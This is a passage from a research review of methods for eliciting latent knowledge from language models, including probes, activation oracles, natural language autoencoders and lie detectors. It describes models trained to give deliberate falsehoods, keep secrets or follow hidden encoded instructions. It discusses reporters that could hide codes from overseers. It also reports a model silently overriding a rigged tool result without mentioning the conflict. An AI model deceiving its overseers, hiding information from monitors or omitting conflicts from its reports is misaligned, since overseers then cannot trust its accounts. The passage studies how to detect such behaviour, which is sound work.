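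The scores also can't show whether the predictor kept track of the diamond. Roger and colleagues removed from the test set any program in which the diamond was safe but a sensor would have reported it safe even if it weren't. A detector could therefore do well by recognising tampering, without any information about where the diamond was, and a lazy predictor could pass the test. Recognising tampering is still enough for an owner who rejects every plan that tampers.

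### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

In the next experiment, the model itself gives false answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, it looks only for words such as "not" and "never". The researchers trained eight models on each of 12 datasets, 96 in total.

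They then trained linear probes on the models' activations. In the most demanding test, a probe learned from the easiest quarter of the questions, always with Alice's name, and had to find the correct answers to the hardest quarter with Bob's name. They measured success as

share of the gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers set the floor at 0.53, and a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions set the ceiling at 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between them. When the questions didn't also get harder, the best method recovered 89%. Results varied by subject, from 92% on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere to 40% on science questions.

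Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well as the best one on the training distribution. This rule requires no examples of false answers.

The experiment also provides some evidence against lazy predictors. A model can look for the word "not" without working out whether one sentence implies another, yet the best probe still recovered 86% of the gap on those questions. But the models had only brief extra training, and most of it changed few of their parameters. When training could change all the parameters, the share recovered by the best method fell from 76% to 69% across the models compared. Longer training on Bob's answers might make a model more likely to stop working out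 the truth.

A probe that predicted the model's own answer would fail in Bob's prompts, but a probe that predicted what Alice would say would pass everywhere, because Alice is right even about the hardest questions. Unlike Alice, the vault's owner can be wrong, because a good enough fake would fool her. The experiment can't separate a direct translator from a human simulator, because it has no questions that the trusted speaker gets wrong but the model gets right. It also has no sensors to tamper with. The researchers could calculate the scores because they knew all the answers.

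### Probes trained without labels

If human labels make the human simulator possible, developers might do better without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes a question, makes one version that ends in "yes" and another that ends in "no", and trains a probe on the activations to minimise

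(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²,

where p_yes and p_no are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions. The first term makes them add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that avoids committing itself by giving both a probability of one half.

Many probes other than a truth probe have zero loss. One could give "yes" a probability of 1 when the question mentions a camera and 0 when it doesn't, and give "no" the opposite probabilities. A probe for what the owner believes would also have zero loss if she always had a definite opinion. So even without labels, the loss doesn't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

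Farquhar and colleagues argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be knowledge. Even if a probe finds knowledge, that knowledge may belong to a character the model is simulating. Levinstein and Herrmann reached a similarly sceptical conclusion in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023).

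Contrast-consistent search already removes one distracting feature, the difference in wording between the "yes" and "no" versions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove others by grouping similar pairs of activations and normalising each group separately. This could help with features such as whether the question mentions a camera, but the method gives no reason to prefer the model's own beliefs to an equally consistent set that the model attributes to someone else.

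Mallen and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search and a related method that looks for the direction in which the two versions of each question differ most. The table shows how much of the gap each recovered on Bob's hard questions.

| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | 75% | Not applicable |
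| Contrast-consistent search | 54% | 15% |
| Direction of greatest difference | 54% | 36% |

Methods without labels can train on questions nobody can answer, which is their main attraction, but including those questions made both methods worse. Varying the wording of the questions was also a problem. On one model, contrast-consistent search recovered 67% of the gap with a single template and nothing with a mixture of templates, while the method with labels fell only from 87% to 83%. However, the methods without labels rarely switched to the model's false answers, and Mallen and colleagues hope somebody can give a method with labels the same tendency.

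### Models that answer questions about activations

A reporter for the vault would have to answer whatever the owner asked, whereas a probe answers only the one question its designer chose in advance. More recently, researchers have trained a second language model to read activations and answer questions in words, and they often test it on a model that is keeping a secret.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to play the word game Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the training data or the prompt. They could recover the word both by examining the model's internal state and by methods that used only its outputs.

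Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built a general-purpose model for such cases that answers questions about another model's activations. This oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine, the target. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation from the target to the oracle's own, after scaling the two to the same length. They train the oracle to answer correctly on roughly one million examples, which include questions about the target's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after a passage.

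The oracle's training included no activations from a secret-keeping model. When asked a single question, it named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. When a model had learned to follow instructions hidden in an encoded message, the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. The oracle also outperformed the earlier methods on a model that had learned to assume the user was a man or a woman and to deny knowing which.

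A reporter that simulates someone reading the prompt should do badly on these tests, because the prompt doesn't reveal the secret. The tests therefore give better evidence of reading activations than the Alice and Bob experiment does. But the best method that used only the model's outputs still beat the oracle on one of the three tasks, by getting the model to continue a message in the user's voice that began with words like "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues also found that simple prompting worked well for detecting when a model had made something up.

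The oracle is often wrong, and because nobody trained it to express uncertainty, it answers even when it has little information. This would be a serious fault in a vault, because an owner who received a confident "yes" about the diamond couldn't tell whether the oracle had found information about the diamond in the predictor's state or had found nothing.

More training on similar cases may not fix such failures. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained further on activations from Taboo models could develop blind spots for particular concepts instead of becoming better specialists. Someone who checked such an oracle on other concepts could trust it too much.

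### Whether explanations add anything to the input

An explainer can answer correctly without learning anything about what the target knows. It can reconstruct the target's input text from the activations, then answer from its own knowledge. In the vault example, such an explainer would be much like a human simulator.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether explainers read anything beyond the input by comparing answers given with and without activations. They used six sets of factual questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. An explainer that read the activations of Llama 3.1 averaged 64% accuracy, and so did the same model when given only the input text and the question. For Ministral, another language model, the text alone gave better results, at 68% to 61%. The researchers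 also trained a network to reconstruct the input from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were as accurate as the explainer's on many of the questions. Good results on these questions therefore can't show that an explainer reads anything beyond the input.

They then trained a target model on facts about made-up people, and had an explainer that was never trained on those facts look for them in the target's activations.

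| What the target had learned about each person | Explainer's accuracy on country of origin | Accuracy from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the name | 72% | 36% |
| The same facts, shuffled between people | 3% | 2% |
| Invented names and invented facts | 0% | 0% |

The explainer seemed to do well when it could guess a country from a name. Once the facts no longer fit the names, its answers matched the original facts better than they matched the facts the target had learned.

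In the reverse experiment, only the explainer had learned the invented facts. The target's activations should not have contained them, but the explainer still named the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time. With at most ten possible foods, lucky guesses could explain some of this but probably not most of it. Li and colleagues conclude that explainers often report their own knowledge. This failure differs from simulating the owner, but it could look the same to her. If the explainer had learned that bolted vaults are safe, it might give that answer whatever the predictor had computed about a particular plan.

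Karvonen and colleagues used their own version of the shuffled facts and got somewhat better results. The accuracy of oracles for open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with it, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. They point out that the highest possible score is unknown. The targets could state the facts more than 80% of the time when asked open questions, but did little better than chance when asked yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The facts may not have been in the activations in a form that any reader could use.

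A cleaner control gives several models the same text but a different secret each. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained three copies of each of four base models, one to conceal each of the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The explainers had never encountered these copies, but their explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. An explainer that only reconstructed the text would have given the same answer for all three copies, so the word must have come from the activations. However, the researchers had planted the word, and the model needed it constantly to choose its hints.

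*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests explanations on facts that nobody planted in the model. One is the native language of an English essay's author. Knowing it would help a model predict the next word, but the model isn't trained to mention it. To check that this knowledge is hidden, the researchers also give the model the essay and ask it directly, using 32 wordings of the question. If the model can name the language when asked, the owner of a real system could get the same information more easily by asking than by using the explanation.

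Another remedy, from *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), is to train an explainer to describe an activation without seeing the question, then have a second model answer from the description. The explainer can't tailor its description to the answer somebody expects, and people can read the description. But the explainer could still describe a normal room because it had reconstructed the video, so the control with three secrets is still needed.

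### Explanations that another model must decode

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, so they depend on the same kind of training data as the original reporter. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use the target's activations as the training signal instead. One model turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and a second tries to reconstruct h from z alone. Training minimises the average of

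‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²,

where z is the explanation of h. Perfect reconstruction would account for 100% of the variation in the activations. The finished systems, trained on three versions of Claude, reached 60–80%.

Entrants in ARC's 2022 contest proposed something similar, and ARC objected that a reporter could hide a code in its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by rewording the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. This is encouraging for these models, but ARC's worst case involves a code that is itself consistent and believable, and such a code could survive translation.

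The explanations might still describe what somebody would think of the text rather than what the model was thinking. Before the main training, both models learn from summaries of the input that another version of Claude wrote, and these alone account for 30–40% of the variation. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all the tasks they used to track progress in training. They found that explanations often made false claims about the input. For example, when the input was a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more reliable than those that didn't. These checks cover only claims about the text, because nobody has an independent record of what the model was thinking.

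Editing an explanation gives some evidence that it describes something the model uses. In one test, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. But a person could have learned about the reward by reading the prompt, so the test doesn't show that an explanation can reveal something a person would miss.

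A case from the testing of Opus 4.6 before its release is closer to a deceptive sensor. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. A separate analysis of which internal features influenced the answer supported this. The explanations revealed what the model did with a false reading, but anyone who could do the sum might have guessed it. Also, only the tool's output was false, so the model could check it against the problem itself. It couldn't do this from inside a wholly simulated feed.

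The same testing produced a rare example of a fact the researchers didn't know. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it, as though the model had inferred that it was the user's first language. In one case, the message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to champagne. They suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response hadn't. This is better evidence than recovering a planted secret. However, the researchers could confirm it because the training data existed outside the model, and the owner of a thoroughly tampered vault may have no such record.

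### Lie detectors and honesty training

Other researchers ask whether a model believes what it has just said. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements, and verified the beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Across 31 other models of up to a trillion parameters, which were prompted to lie, all four detectors he tested did better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

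Cooney points out that this comparison favours the judge because he selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. A belief that never appears there would be harder for the judge to catch and for a researcher to verify. The tests therefore provide the least evidence about such beliefs, for which the owner most needs a reporter.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on them. Many failed to identify the falsehoods, especially when they had to compare correct and incorrect answers from the same character. If a probe can follow a character's beliefs instead of the facts, a probe attached to the vault's predictor might follow the beliefs of an owner watching a false feed. The researchers recommend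 training on data in which the truth doesn't coincide with other concepts, but for the vault that would require cases in which people know that the owner is wrong.

Honesty training tries to make the model report its own knowledge, without an outside reader. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside a model, which can use the model's internal states directly when it reports on them. The method draws support from findings that models explain their own computations better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers the more mundane explanation that a model's activations are already in a form it can process, whereas a different model first has to learn to translate them. In experiments by Li and colleagues, an explainer from a different model family did far worse than one from the same family. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a single explainer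 to read activations from several kinds of model, so the poor performance across families may come from a lack of training.

Even with easy access to the right activations, the second persona could learn to admit only what an informed auditor would suspect, because its trainers can reward only the reports they can check.
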